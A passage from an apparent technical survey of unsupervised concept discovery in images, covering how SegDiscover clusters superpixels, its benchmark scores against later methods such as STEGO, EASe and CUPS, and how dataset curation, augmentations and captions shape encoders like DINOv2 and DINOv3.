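SegDiscover drops the class labels, looks for one set of concepts across a whole image collection, and adds a step for context. Huang and colleagues mention that a small piece of wall can end up labelled as sky. To follow such a piece through the procedure, suppose it belongs to a pale house, is roughly square, and covers 3% of the photograph.

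The program first divides the photograph into superpixels, small connected patches of similar pixels, with a standard algorithm from 2004. This often splits one wall into several patches because the light on it is uneven. A merging rule then tries to repair the damage. For each patch, the program computes

$$p = \frac{\text{perimeter}}{\sqrt{\text{area}}},$$

which is 4 for a square and larger for long or ragged shapes. It merges a patch into a neighbour of similar average hue if $p$ is above 9, or if the patch covers less than $0.001 \times p^2$ of the image. For a square, the second threshold is 1.6% of the image. Our piece of wall is twice that size, so it remains a separate patch.

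Next, the program crops the image to the smallest box that contains the patch, fills the rest of the box with the average colour of the dataset, and enlarges the result. An encoder turns this picture into an embedding. The default encoder was trained on ImageNet photographs with DeepCluster-V2, a self-supervised method. The picture of our patch is smooth and pale, with no roof or window to identify it, so its embedding is close to those of overcast skies.

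The third step is clustering. Plain k-means works badly here because some concepts are much more varied than others, and assigning every patch to the nearest centre tends to split the varied concepts and absorb the compact ones into other clusters. SegDiscover therefore uses k-means to make 200 small clusters, then merges them into 27 with spectral clustering, which treats the 200 centres as a network with links between similar ones and cuts it where the links are weak. Spectral clustering needs the similarity of every pair of points. That takes a table of 40,000 entries for 200 centres but would take 40 billion for 200,000 individual patches, so SegDiscover doesn't apply it to the patches directly. Our patch joins a small cluster of smooth, pale patches, which becomes part of the concept that a person would call "sky".

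Finally, each pixel receives the number of its patch's concept, and a segmentation network learns to predict these numbers from whole photographs. The training loss for an image is

$$-\sum_{h,w} \log q_{h,w}(y_{h,w}),$$

where $y_{h,w}$ is the concept that clustering gave to the pixel in row $h$ and column $w$, and $q_{h,w}(y_{h,w})$ is the probability that the network gives to that concept.

It may seem odd that a network trained on a wrong label could correct it. Suppose the collection contains 100 pale patches below a roof, which look so similar in context that the network treats them all the same. Clustering has put 90 of them under "wall" and 10 under "sky". If $q$ is the probability that the network gives to "wall", the average loss is

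$$-0.9\log q - 0.1\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.9$. The final map shows the most probable concept, so all 100 patches become wall, including ours.

In effect, the context step gives patches with similar surroundings the label that most of them already have. If clustering had put 60 of the 100 patches under "sky", the step would have spread the mistake to the other 40. The step also works only if the network does not memorise individual patches. Huang and colleagues make memorising harder by training on altered copies of the photographs, much like those used to train self-supervised encoders.

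A more serious limitation is that context comes in only after clustering has fixed the list of concepts, so it can move a patch from one concept to another but can't create a new one. If every patch of swimming pool had gone into the same cluster as the sky, the network would have no separate label to learn for pools, however different their surroundings.

### How well the concepts matched human labels

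Huang and colleagues tested their concepts against the human labels of COCO-Stuff and of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Their main measure was mean intersection over union (mIoU), the standard score for segmentation. For a class $c$, let $P_c$ be the pixels that a method assigns to the class and $T_c$ the pixels that the human labels assign to it. Then

$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{|P_c \cap T_c|}{|P_c \cup T_c|},$$

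and mIoU is the average over all classes, usually given as a percentage. If the sky covers 1,000 pixels and a method marks 1,000 pixels as sky, 800 of them correctly, the two areas together cover 1,200 pixels and the score for sky is 67%. Rare classes count as much as common ones.

The discovered concepts have no names, so someone first has to match them to the human classes. In the main test, each concept went to the class that covered most of its pixels. Several concepts could share a class, and a class that got no concept scored zero. These were the results in 2022:

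| Method | COCO-Stuff | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| MaskContrast | 8.86 | 3.14 |
| Modified DeepCluster | 5.68 | 9.36 |
| PiCIE | 11.79 | 10.29 |
| SegDiscover without the context step | 11.55 | 10.65 |
| SegDiscover | 14.34 | 13.92 |

PiCIE, the best earlier method, groups individual pixels by their embeddings and trains those embeddings to stay consistent when the image changes colour or shape. SegDiscover beat it on both datasets, but 14% is still a low score, partly because the default version matched only 18 of the 27 COCO-Stuff classes. It found no concept for food, kitchen items or accessories, for example. If the nine unmatched classes scored zero, the 18 matched ones averaged about 21.5%.

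SegDiscover's lead on COCO-Stuff comes entirely from its context step, which gives the network whole images and also trains it on altered copies. A related score that weights each class by its size was 33.35 after clustering, 36.42 after training the network without altered copies, and 40.11 after training with them. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the altered copies, which mainly make the network less sensitive to position and colour. There is still evidence that context itself helps, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

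Making many clusters first and merging them later also mattered. The final number of concepts was always 27, but the score depended on how many clusters k-means made at the start:

| Initial clusters | mIoU on COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|
| 27 | 11.15 |
| 50 | 13.23 |
| 100 | 14.83 |
| 200 | 14.34 |

With 27 initial clusters, SegDiscover did slightly worse than PiCIE. Merging the irregular patches did not by itself improve the score, which fell from 10.13 to 9.97.

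When Huang and colleagues swapped the encoder, they got 10.12 with one trained on ImageNet's labels and between 13.38 and 14.34 with three self-supervised ones. They suspect that a network trained to name the main object in a photograph also learns to respond to what usually surrounds the object, which makes its segments too large. The scores support using self-supervised encoders to discover concepts, but the supervised encoder yielded concepts for 21 of the 27 classes, three more than the default encoder. It seems to have found more of the human categories but outlined them less accurately.

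SegDiscover's lead over PiCIE on Cityscapes nearly disappears when each concept must be matched to a different class. SegDiscover then scores 10.29 and PiCIE 10.15, and PiCIE gets far more pixels right (60% against 43%). SegDiscover splits roads and buildings into several concepts, and only one concept can count for each class under this rule. Published scores for PiCIE also vary. *DynaGuide* (2026) lists it at 14.4 on COCO, about level with SegDiscover. Huang and colleagues think the original evaluation of PiCIE mistakenly used centre-cropped images, which may explain the higher figure.

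In another experiment, the researchers froze the trained network and added a single layer trained on COCO-Stuff's human labels. SegDiscover's score rose from 14.34 to 35.29, while PiCIE's rose only from 11.79 to 12.62. SegDiscover's network evidently contained much more information about the human categories than its 27 concepts captured. On Cityscapes, however, the extra layer made almost no difference (13.92 before and 13.90 after).

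Huang and colleagues set the number of concepts equal to the number of human classes in each dataset, which was 27 for two datasets and 150 for a third, ADE20K. This makes scores easier to compare, but it undermines their claim to have relied only on the three assumptions. Nobody knows even roughly how many natural concepts everyday photographs contain.

Some of the discovered concepts also differ from the human classes in ways that can't raise the score. SegDiscover puts faces and skiers in separate clusters, for example, but both clusters match "person" best. If each concept must be matched to a different class, SegDiscover loses credit for one of them. The clusters don't represent two kinds of people, however, since a face is part of a person and a skier is a whole person.

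### Where the assumptions fail

In the photograph of the woman on the beach, the sand is visible through the shallow water, so the same pixels show both. The pixels where her shadow falls show both sand and shadow. SegDiscover assigns only one concept to each pixel, so it must either ignore one of the two or use up a concept on the combination.

When properties vary independently, a method that gives each pixel a single label needs a separate label for every combination of them to distinguish them all. If a surface can be wet or dry, sunlit or shaded, rough or smooth, sloping or flat, and light or dark, there are $2^5 = 32$ combinations, more than SegDiscover's 27 concepts. Representing the same properties as directions would take only five directions.

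Colour is a property rather than a region. Ghorbani and colleagues described one of ACE's clusters of blue segments as "blue color", but that cluster could include only segments that were mostly blue and had few other distinguishing features. ACE would probably group a blue car door with other car doors, even though it is just as blue. The researchers acknowledge that their method covers only concepts that take the form of groups of pixels. In its review of the field, *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) likewise says that ACE assumes superpixels represent meaningful concepts.

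Parts cause a different problem, because a wheel is both a wheel and part of a car. ACE partly avoids this by segmenting each photograph at three scales, so a pixel can belong to a wheel at one scale and to a car at another. SegDiscover uses one scale, so a pixel can belong to only one of them. More recent methods leave the choice to the user. *UnSAMv2* (2025) learns from unlabelled images to divide a scene at any scale, which the user sets with a single number. *INSID3* (2026) uses the features of DINOv3, a self-supervised encoder, to find in a new image the category, part or particular individual shown in an example, without further training. These results suggest that self-supervised features contain many reasonable ways to divide an image, and that the features alone don't single out one of them.

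The assumption that patches of the same concept look alike fails most obviously when one thing has several appearances. ACE produced three separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean. Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the classifier represented these as different things or whether a better method would have joined them. SegDiscover's merging step could in principle join them, because spectral clustering can link wavy water to calm water through patches that look intermediate. But the same kind of chain can lead from dry sand to damp sand, then to sand under a thin layer of water, and finally to the sea. The program has to cut this chain somewhere, and the location of the cut depends partly on the requirement to produce 27 concepts.

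Methods that smooth their results also assume that neighbouring pixels with similar texture belong together. This works for compact objects, but Singh, Nihal and Hoskere (2026), in *Excite, Attend and Segment (EASe)*, point out that it can fill the gaps between thin structures, such as cracks in buildings, or join separate ones. SegDiscover's merging rule carries a similar risk, because it merges a patch with a $p$ above 9 into its surroundings if their hues are similar. A rectangle has a $p$ above 9 if it is more than about 18 times as long as it is wide, as a lamp post or a cable might be. Huang and colleagues also found that SegDiscover may fail on distant objects and on objects with vague boundaries.

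Context is the most useful of the three assumptions when scenes have a standard layout. In one COCO-Stuff photograph, clustering had assigned the sky to the same concept as buildings, and the context step corrected this. But a vote among patches with similar surroundings will also overrule assignments that are unusual but correct. If sky shows through a small gap in a wall, and most pale patches in that position are wall, the network will probably assign the gap to wall too. It is unclear how the vote should treat a sky painted on a wall, since that depends on whether the concept is about the object or its appearance.

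### What has improved since 2022

Scores have risen considerably, and part of the increase came quickly from better encoders. STEGO, which Hamilton and colleagues also published in 2022, groups features from the self-supervised encoder DINO. It reached 28.2 on COCO-Stuff, about twice SegDiscover's score. The highest recent scores are close to 50, but they come from a different kind of test.

*DiffCut* (Couairon, Shukor et al., 2024) treats each image as a network of patches with links between similar ones. It cuts the network in two where the links are weakest, then keeps cutting the pieces until any further cut would separate patches that are too similar. The number of segments can therefore vary from image to image. DiffCut measures similarity using features from a version of Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator. The generator was trained on captioned pictures, so its features aren't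 independent of human language, even though DiffCut gives it no text.

EASe, the method of Singh and colleagues, starts from DINOv3 instead. Most methods compare patches, and a crack much thinner than a patch can disappear from the patch's embedding. EASe therefore first learns to estimate an embedding for each pixel, using the full-resolution image as a guide. It then groups the pixels and merges the groups step by step, which gives a series of segmentations from fine to coarse. Singh and colleagues report the following scores for STEGO, DiffCut and EASe:

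| Method | COCO-Stuff | Cityscapes | Does a concept keep its identity across images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegDiscover (2022) | 14.34 | 13.92 | yes |
| STEGO (2022) | 28.2 | 21.0 | yes |
| DiffCut (2024) | 49.1 | 30.6 | no |
| EASe (2026) | 50.9 | 32.8 | no |

The last column matters most here. SegDiscover has to use the same concept for sky in every photograph, and the test matches that concept to a human class once for the whole dataset. DiffCut and EASe divide each image separately, and the test matches their segments to the labelled areas afterwards. Their segments aren't linked across images, so these methods can score well without a recurring concept of sky. They are evidence that a method can outline meaningful regions without training on segmentation labels, but they don't produce a concept basis.

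This also affects one of EASe's most striking results. On aerial pictures of damaged roofs, EASe scored 58.4, while a network trained on human labels scored 52.0. The largest difference was for exposed interiors, which make up only 0.2% of the pixels. EASe scored 50.2 on these and the supervised network scored 1.0. A method without labels may plausibly do better on kinds of damage with few labelled examples. But the supervised network had to name each type of damage itself, while the evaluation supplied the names for EASe's segments.

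EASe's mIoU of 54.2 on photographs of cracked surfaces is weak evidence that it can find the cracks. There are only two classes, crack and background, so labelling every pixel as background would score nearly 50 if the cracks were thin enough. On a stricter measure, which compares the centre lines of the cracks, EASe scored 11.3, DiffCut 0.9 and a supervised network 65.9.

EASe also needs some human help to decide how finely to divide an image. Singh and colleagues use up to 200 annotated images from each dataset to choose a level from the series of segmentations. The method selects different levels from the same candidates for COCO-Stuff's 27 classes and for another benchmark with 80 kinds of object, so its high scores don't show that concepts have one correct scale.

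A second line of work adds information that still images lack. *Scene-Centric Unsupervised Panoptic Segmentation* (Hahn, Reich and colleagues, 2025) uses depth and motion to separate individual objects as well as kinds of region. Its method, CUPS, learns from video recorded by two cameras side by side. A program estimates how each point moves in three dimensions and groups the points that move together as a rigid body. This grouping is partly random, so the researchers repeat it and keep only regions that appear in at least 80% of the runs.

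CUPS combines these moving regions with clusters of DINO features. If enough of a cluster lies inside moving regions, CUPS treats it as a kind of object, such as a car. Otherwise, it treats the cluster as background material, such as road. A network then learns from the combined result. During training, Hahn and colleagues don't penalise the network for detecting an object where nothing moved, so it can generalise from moving cars to parked ones.

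Motion helps because similarity can't separate two cars standing side by side. MaskCut, which relies on similar features, tends to mark both cars as one region. On Cityscapes, only 6.5% of its object outlines were accurate, compared with 59.6% of those that CUPS obtained from motion. Motion also provides a reason to treat a car as a unit without relying on human vocabulary, since the car's parts move together. It doesn't help with sky, sand or walls, or show whether a car and a lorry are the same concept.

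CUPS scored 26.8 on Cityscapes, up from 23.1 for the best earlier method in the same comparison. Unlike DiffCut and EASe, it uses the same concepts across all images. A version of the network trained on human labels scored much higher, at 76.7. Comparisons across papers need some care, since Hahn and colleagues list DiffSeg at 15.2 on this dataset and Singh and colleagues list it at 21.2.

Object discovery usually relies on slot attention, which starts with a preset number of vectors called slots. Each slot repeatedly takes a weighted average of the image features that fit it best, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from the slots, ideally with one slot for each object. According to *FORLA* (2025), this can work poorly on complex photographs when training starts from scratch, so recent versions begin with a pretrained encoder and rebuild its features instead of the pixels. *Motion-Refined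 DINOSAUR for Unsupervised Multi-Object Discovery* (2025) improves DINOSAUR, an influential method of this kind, by using video frames in which the camera stands still, so that anything that moves is probably an object. It claims the best results on two datasets, KITTI and TRI-PD. These methods still assume that a scene consists of separate objects. *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* (2025) reports that even an improved predecessor assigned slots ambiguously and needed a later step to rejoin objects it had split.

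*Enhancing Object Discovery for Unsupervised Instance Segmentation and Object Detection* (Feng, Gao and Li, 2025) obtains outlines for several objects from a single cut through the network of patches, with no clustering. *S2-UniSeg* (2025) claims the best score for unsupervised segmentation on COCO-Stuff's 27 classes and a gain of 5.1 points in panoptic quality on COCO, from a base of only about 11. Panoptic quality is a score out of 100 that rewards accurate outlines and the separation of individual objects. *DynaGuide* reports an mIoU of 42.18 on COCO, but it describes 45.59 as outperforming a rival's 54.10, so its comparisons aren't reliable. *Scene-Centric Unsupervised Video Panoptic Segmentation* (2026) extends CUPS to tracking objects through a video. Tracking could help with objects whose appearance changes, because a program can follow a car as it turns and learn that its front and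 side belong together.

These methods generally match human labels better, but they don't show that the matched categories are natural. Hahn and colleagues varied the number of categories in CUPS, and panoptic quality on Cityscapes rose from 27.8 with 27 categories to 30.3 with 40 and 30.6 with 54. The evaluation assigns each surplus category to the human class it overlaps most, which gives finer divisions an advantage, so the higher scores don't mean that street scenes contain 54 natural concepts.

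Hahn and colleagues write that matching a desired set of categories "cannot be accomplished in a purely unsupervised fashion". To test how much labelling is needed, they kept most of the network fixed and trained only its final segmentation parts on 60 annotated images, 2% of the Cityscapes labels. Panoptic quality rose from 27.8 to 43.6, which is 70% of what full supervision achieves. Much of the missing score was therefore due to missing information about which divisions the annotators had in mind, which a few dozen examples were enough to convey. The fixed part of the network already had enough visual information to separate many of the Cityscapes classes.

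## Where human choices enter without labels

An encoder like DINOv2 is trained without labels, but people took the photographs it learned from, chose which ones to keep, decided which differences between images it should ignore, and judged each version by its score on labelled tests. Any of these choices could shape the concepts that a method later finds in the encoder.

### Who took the photographs

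People tend to photograph a beach in good weather, from eye level, with somebody near the middle of the frame. One standard collection, YFCC, holds about 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, dating from 2007 to 2012. *e-means* (2026) describes them as mostly varied amateur photographs, with some CCTV frames, screenshots and blank images. Concepts found in such a collection reflect what people chose to photograph and upload.

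In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros proposed a test for this kind of bias, which they called "Name That Dataset". If image collections were fair samples of the same visual world, it should be hard for a program to identify which collection a picture came from. Their classifier distinguished 12 collections with accuracy well above chance.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with six far larger collections. They trained a network on a million images from each of three collections and tested it on 10,000 new images from each. For YFCC and two collections of captioned web pictures, CC and DataComp, the network identified the source of 84.7% of the images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy was above 80% for 16 of the 20 possible trios. The other four included both DataComp and LAION, which come from the same crawl of the web. When they split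 a single collection at random into fake datasets, the network could only tell them apart by memorising individual images.

Even when a self-supervised network was trained on a mixture of collections without source labels, a single linear layer on its embeddings identified an image's source 78% of the time. A concept dictionary for such a network could therefore contain an atom that represents little more than "Flickr photograph".

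Researchers dispute what the networks pick up on. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point out that the collections differ in original image size, and that shrinking all the images to one size leaves faint traces. Networks could use these traces to identify the source even for computer-generated patterns with no meaningful content. This would explain why a tiny network with 7,000 parameters scored 72.4% on Liu and He's task while 20 human experts averaged 45.4%.

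Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped DINOv2 embeddings into as many clusters as there were collections, and the clusters matched the collections little better than chance. They conclude that the collections differ much less in content than the classifier results suggest. If so, most of the apparent bias would be an artefact of resizing. But clustering picks up the largest differences between images, such as indoor versus outdoor scenes, and can miss smaller differences in content that a classifier would find. DINOv2 may also fail to capture content that its training images lacked, as the researchers acknowledge.

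Both explanations are a problem for concept discovery. Traces of resizing could produce a spurious concept, and differences in content would make the list of concepts depend on the collection. One check is whether any atom predicts an image's source, and whether it still does after matching the collections for original image size. Another comes from a 2015 study by Model and Shamir, described in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024). They cut a small, seemingly blank piece of background from each picture and tried to classify the picture from that alone. If this works, the classifier is using something about how people took the pictures.

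An encoder's performance can also vary with the region and income of the households photographed. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, tested their largest encoder on household photographs from 54 countries. It scored 89.7 on European homes and 74.0 on African ones, and 90.5 on high-income homes and 67.4 on low-income ones. SEERv2, an encoder trained on geographically diverse images, had even larger gaps, so geographic diversity alone did not eliminate them.

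### How DINOv2 and DINOv3 got their training images

Oquab and colleagues started with 1.2 billion images from the web and kept those that resembled images in existing research datasets. They computed an embedding for every image with a self-supervised encoder trained on ImageNet-22k, a collection of 14 million images. They then retrieved the 4 most similar web images for each ImageNet-22k image, and the 32 most similar for each image in the smaller ImageNet-1k. For small datasets, they divided the web images into 100,000 clusters and sampled from the clusters that contained more than three of the dataset's images, up to a million images per dataset. They retrieved a million web images this way for a dataset of 1,020 flower pictures, and a million for one of 3,334 aircraft pictures.

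DINOv2's training set, LVD-142M, has 142 million images. About 112 million of them, or 79%, are either ImageNet-22k images or web images retrieved for their similarity to ImageNet. ImageNet's creators started with a list of named categories and used search engines to find pictures for each. So human vocabulary influenced which photographs were in the training set, even though the encoder was trained without labels.

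To test what this selection achieved, Oquab and colleagues trained the same type of encoder for the same number of steps on LVD-142M and on 142 million random images from the same web source:

| Test | Random web images | LVD-142M |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k (objects) | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs of objects) | 59.4 | 73.9 |
| iNaturalist 2018 (species) | 68.0 | 82.3 |
| Oxford (finding the same landmark) | 54.3 | 64.6 |
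| Places205 (kinds of scene) | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| ADE20K (dividing scenes into labelled regions) | 48.5 | 47.7 |

Selecting the images made a large difference for species and difficult objects but almost none for scenes. On ADE20K, training on random images gave a slightly better score, even though LVD-142M includes a million images chosen for their resemblance to ADE20K. This is some evidence that an encoder would learn to tell sand from sky without curation, while finer distinctions between animals may depend more on ImageNet. However, two encoders can have the same benchmark scores while containing different concepts.

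To train the model in *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They grouped the images' DINOv2 embeddings into a hierarchy of clusters, with 200 million at the finest level and 25,000 at the coarsest, and sampled evenly across the hierarchy to get 1.689 billion images. They added images retrieved because they resembled those in research datasets, and also included several such datasets in full, among them ImageNet.

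The even sampling gives rare things more weight, but DINOv2 determines what counts as a separate thing. If it puts wet and dry sand in one cluster, they share a single quota.

ImageNet-1k also has an influence on DINOv3 far out of proportion to its size, because one in ten training batches contains only its images. With 4,096 images per batch and a million steps, training uses each of ImageNet-1k's 1.28 million images about 320 times, compared with about twice on average for the other images.

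Later projects inherit these choices. *SigLino* (2025) uses DINOv3 embeddings to select 200 million images from a pool of 2.3 billion. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) follows DINOv2's method, starting from ImageNet and over twenty other datasets. About five sixths of its 161 million images come from retrieval. Agreement on a concept between encoders like these is weaker evidence than agreement between encoders trained on unrelated images.

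People choose photographs a second time when they extract the concepts. Fel and colleagues built their DINOv2 dictionary from 1.4 million images in ImageNet-1k, which has many categories for individual animal species. Learning a second dictionary from street scenes or aerial photographs with the same encoder would show how many atoms depend on that choice.

### What the encoder learns to ignore

People also choose how to alter the photographs in self-supervised training, and each alteration teaches the encoder to ignore some difference. *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Purushwalkam and Gupta, 2020) lists the standard ones: cropping, mirroring, blurring, removing colour, and changing brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

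Take colour. Let $x$ be a photograph of a red cup, and let $t$ be a hue shift that turns the cup blue. Training pushes the encoder $f$ towards

$$f(t(x)) = f(x).$$

If this held exactly, every concept computed from the embedding would have the same value for both cups, and no clustering method or dictionary could recover the difference.

In practice the encoder learns to ignore colour only approximately. Suppose shape contributes a variance of 1 to the embedding, and training has shrunk colour's signal from the same size to a tenth of it, so its variance is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. Colour then makes up about 1% of the total. Fel and colleagues' dictionary accounts for a little over 88% of the variance in DINOv2's embeddings, so a property of this size could fall entirely within the variance it misses. A linear classifier trained to detect colour could still find it by multiplying the weak signal by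 ten. The encoder would then contain colour even though the dictionary had no colour concept.

An encoder trained to ignore colour can't be relied on for colour concepts, even if some of its atoms appear to respond to colour. Those atoms may be responding to objects that usually have that colour. For example, an encoder that recognises grass can support a concept that looks like "green" when the test images are lawns, but the concept will fail on a green car.

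Researchers can test in three steps whether altering colours during training keeps an image encoder from learning colour concepts. First, they change only the hue of some photographs and compare how far the embeddings move with how far they move when the object changes. Second, they train a linear classifier to recognise colours on cups and test it on cars. Third, they retrain the encoder without the colour alterations and see whether colour concepts appear. Only the third step can show that the alterations were responsible.

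Purushwalkam and Gupta measured something close to the first step, using photographs of 1,000 objects under lights of different colours. They scored how consistently a network's most stable units responded to the same object. MoCo v2, a popular self-supervised method, scored 99.7 out of 100, but a network trained on ImageNet's labels scored 99.9, so the near-perfect score can't be attributed to self-supervised training in particular. The test also varied the colour of the light rather than the colour of the objects.

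Huang and colleagues consider it an advantage that self-supervised encoders are unaffected by cropping, mirroring and changes in saturation, because they think visual concepts should be too. That is reasonable for chairs, but it rules out "vivid" as a concept. SegDiscover also uses hue when it merges patches, so colour helps set the boundaries of its concepts before the encoder reduces its influence.

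Cropping can have a subtler effect. Two crops from a photograph of a living room may show a couch and a dining table, and training then pushes their embeddings together. On a beach, the same pressure could blur sand and sea into a single "seaside" concept. ImageNet mostly avoids the problem because its photographs usually show one object near the centre, so two crops tend to show parts of the same thing. Purushwalkam and Gupta suspected that self-supervised methods depend on this. They trained MoCo v2 on three sets of images of roughly equal size, then tested how well it supported classification of whole photographs from the Pascal dataset and of single objects cut out of them:

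| Training images | Whole photographs | Single objects |
|---|---|---|
| COCO scenes | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| Objects cut out of COCO scenes | 59.6 | 75.3 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 62.3 | 73.9 |

Training on scenes gave the best result on whole photographs and the worst on single objects. This fits the explanation that learning which objects occur together made the encoder worse at telling them apart. But the differences are only a few points, and when the researchers tested tables against chairs in whole photographs, the gap shrank to 1.3 points.

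*Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2021) disputes that training on scenes does harm. It reports that the default crops nearly always overlap, and that an encoder trained on COCO beat its ImageNet counterpart on some tasks. I think these findings are compatible with such harm, since many tasks don't require separating things that usually appear together. A concept basis does require it, so the worry still applies here. One test would be whether embeddings of sand are closer to those of sea than to those of similar-looking surfaces that rarely appear beside the sea.

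Other methods change how images are cropped. *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* (2021) uses the self-supervised network itself to estimate where the objects are and adjusts the alterations accordingly. *Object-Aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports that crops chosen around objects improve classification, detection and segmentation. These methods may separate couches from tables better, but they assume that objects are the right units.

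Video is a less artificial source of alterations. Purushwalkam and Gupta tracked regions through video clips and trained the encoder to match the same region at two moments. Compared with ordinary training on frames from the same clips, this raised the score on single Pascal objects from 70.9 to 75.9 and made the encoder less sensitive to viewpoint.

Video from a child's head camera involves fewer human choices than uploaded photographs, because nobody frames the shots or picks the best ones. In 2024 Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake reported training neural networks on about 200 hours of such video from one child. Their best encoders reached about 70% of the performance of a strong ImageNet-trained model on average, so networks can learn useful visual structure without posed photographs. People still furnished the child's rooms and chose the toys, and the researchers chose the training method.

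### Captions and benchmark scores

Captions bring language directly into training. An encoder such as CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, which favours keeping what people mention and dropping the rest. Oquab and colleagues compared DINOv2, which is trained without captions, with OpenCLIP, which is trained with them. DINOv2 scored higher on ADE20K segmentation (49.0 against 39.3) and had a lower error in estimating indoor depth (0.344 against 0.541). OpenCLIP was better at recognising objects in sketches (66.4 against 62.5). These differences may arise because people use the word "dog" for both drawings and photographs but rarely mention distances in captions.

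But the comparison can't isolate the effect of captions, because the two encoders also learned from different images and by different methods. DINOv2 was trained partly by filling in hidden patches of images, and adding this task alone raised its ADE20K score from 44.2 to 47.1 in a shorter run. Its training images also included the million chosen to resemble ADE20K.

In 2025, David Fan, Shengbang Tong and colleagues controlled for the first difference by training both kinds of encoder on the same images. They found that the language-free encoders improved faster with size and matched the caption-trained ones on questions about pictures. Siméoni and colleagues describe these results as promising for whole images but disappointing for tasks that need patch-level detail. The results make it less likely that captions are necessary for a capable encoder, but they don't show whether the two kinds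 contain the same concepts.

Captions can also affect an encoder that never reads them, by influencing which images it is trained on. Part of the pool for *SigLino* comes from LAION, a collection of images with accompanying text that its makers filtered using CLIP. An audit therefore has to cover how the images were selected as well as what the encoder received.

Labels can also influence self-supervised methods through the benchmarks used to develop them, which is easy to miss. Oquab and colleagues note that researchers developed most of these methods by checking their scores on ImageNet-1k. They did the same, adding changes to an earlier method one at a time and measuring how accurately the embeddings could be used to sort ImageNet-1k images into their labelled classes. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.0% over the series. Human categories therefore influenced which version of the method they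 kept. Extracting concepts from the discarded versions too could show whether this matters.

### Who set the scale and the number

The encoder's patch size limits how small a concept can be, and DINOv2's patches are 14 pixels wide. Researchers also choose a number of groups before anyone extracts concepts. During training, DINOv2 compares each image with about 128,000 learned reference points, called prototypes, and learns to match two copies of an image to them in the same way. DINOv3 uses about 256,000 prototypes for whole images. Fel and colleagues then chose 32,000 atoms with eight active at a time, and SegDiscover's users set the number of clusters.

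Setting the number of concepts too low will group different things together, while setting it too high can split one thing by minor differences. Halving and doubling each setting would show which concepts persist. A concept that appears only at 32,000 atoms might still be real, but then the choice of 32,000 needs justifying.

### Would the same concepts appear without these choices?

A good reply to all of this is that selection changes how common things are in a collection, as when someone fills it with birds and wings become more common, but can't add a pattern that no photograph shows. Oquab and colleagues' results on scenes also suggest that some abilities hardly depend on curation.

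The reply works best for things with clear boundaries. When differences are gradual, selection can create a division. Suppose patches of sand are spread evenly in wetness from 0 to 1. If a collection keeps every patch below 0.3 or above 0.7 but only one in ten of those in between, the middle 40% of the range holds about 6% of the collected patches. A clustering program will then find two distinct concepts, "dry sand" and "wet sand", and the gap between them comes entirely from the selection.

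To separate the two possibilities, one would change a single human choice, keep everything else the same, and compare the resulting concepts. Oquab and colleagues compare curated and random images in this way, but they compare scores rather than concepts. Comparing concepts would require at least three encoders: two trained on the curated images, starting from different random weights, and one trained on random images. One would extract concepts from all three with the same method, settings and photographs, then match the concepts by the patches on which they are active, because the encoders don't share axes.

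Suppose the concepts of the two encoders trained on curated images match with an average correlation of 0.7. If their concepts also match those of the encoder trained on randomly chosen images at 0.7, curation had no detectable effect on the concepts overall. If that match is only 0.4, curation probably had a large effect. Without the second curated encoder, one might mistake differences that arise between any two training runs for effects of curation. The same design works for colour alterations, crops and captions, but it can't reveal the effect of a choice that all the encoders share, such as using photographs with rectangular frames.

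A concept that disappears when a model is trained on random instead of curated images might be too rare in the random ones. One could test this by adding photographs of it from an independent source and retraining. If the concept returns, curation had only supplied enough examples. A division such as the one between wet and dry sand could be tested by adding the missing photographs of damp sand. If the two concepts then merge into a continuous range, curation had created the boundary.

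## Splitting embeddings into a few active directions

To get concepts out of an encoder's embeddings, researchers can either group image patches or describe each patch as a sum of a few parts from a large stock. The second approach first clearly succeeded on raw pixels, long before anyone tried it on an encoder like DINOv2.

### Edges learned from natural images

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, took patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten pictures of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They assumed that each patch $x$ is roughly a weighted sum of patterns $d_i$. Leaving out a scaling constant, they looked for the patterns and weights that minimise

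$$\Big\|x - \sum_i z_i d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(z_i), \qquad S(z) = \log(1 + z^2).$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the patch. The second penalizes spreading the weights over many patterns. Two weights of 1 give a penalty of $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$, while a single weight of $\sqrt2$, which has the same sum of squares, gives $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error.

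The program starts with 192 random patterns and alternates between two steps. It finds the best weights for each patch with the patterns fixed, then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. After about 400,000 patches, nearly all the patterns looked like short edges or bars, each with its own position, angle and width.

Physiologists had already found that simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex of mammals, respond to similar patterns. This is the clearest early success in the search for visual concepts because the learned patterns matched a measurement that nobody had used in training. The match isn't exact, since the learned patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells. Olshausen and Field also tested the method on artificial images built from known parts, and it recovered the parts even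 when they overlapped. Two other formulas for $S$ gave similar results, so the results don't depend much on the logarithm.

Principal component analysis does worse on natural images. Its patterns spread across the whole patch. It also finds the same patterns in noise that has a photograph's mix of coarse and fine detail but no edges, so they can't describe the edges.

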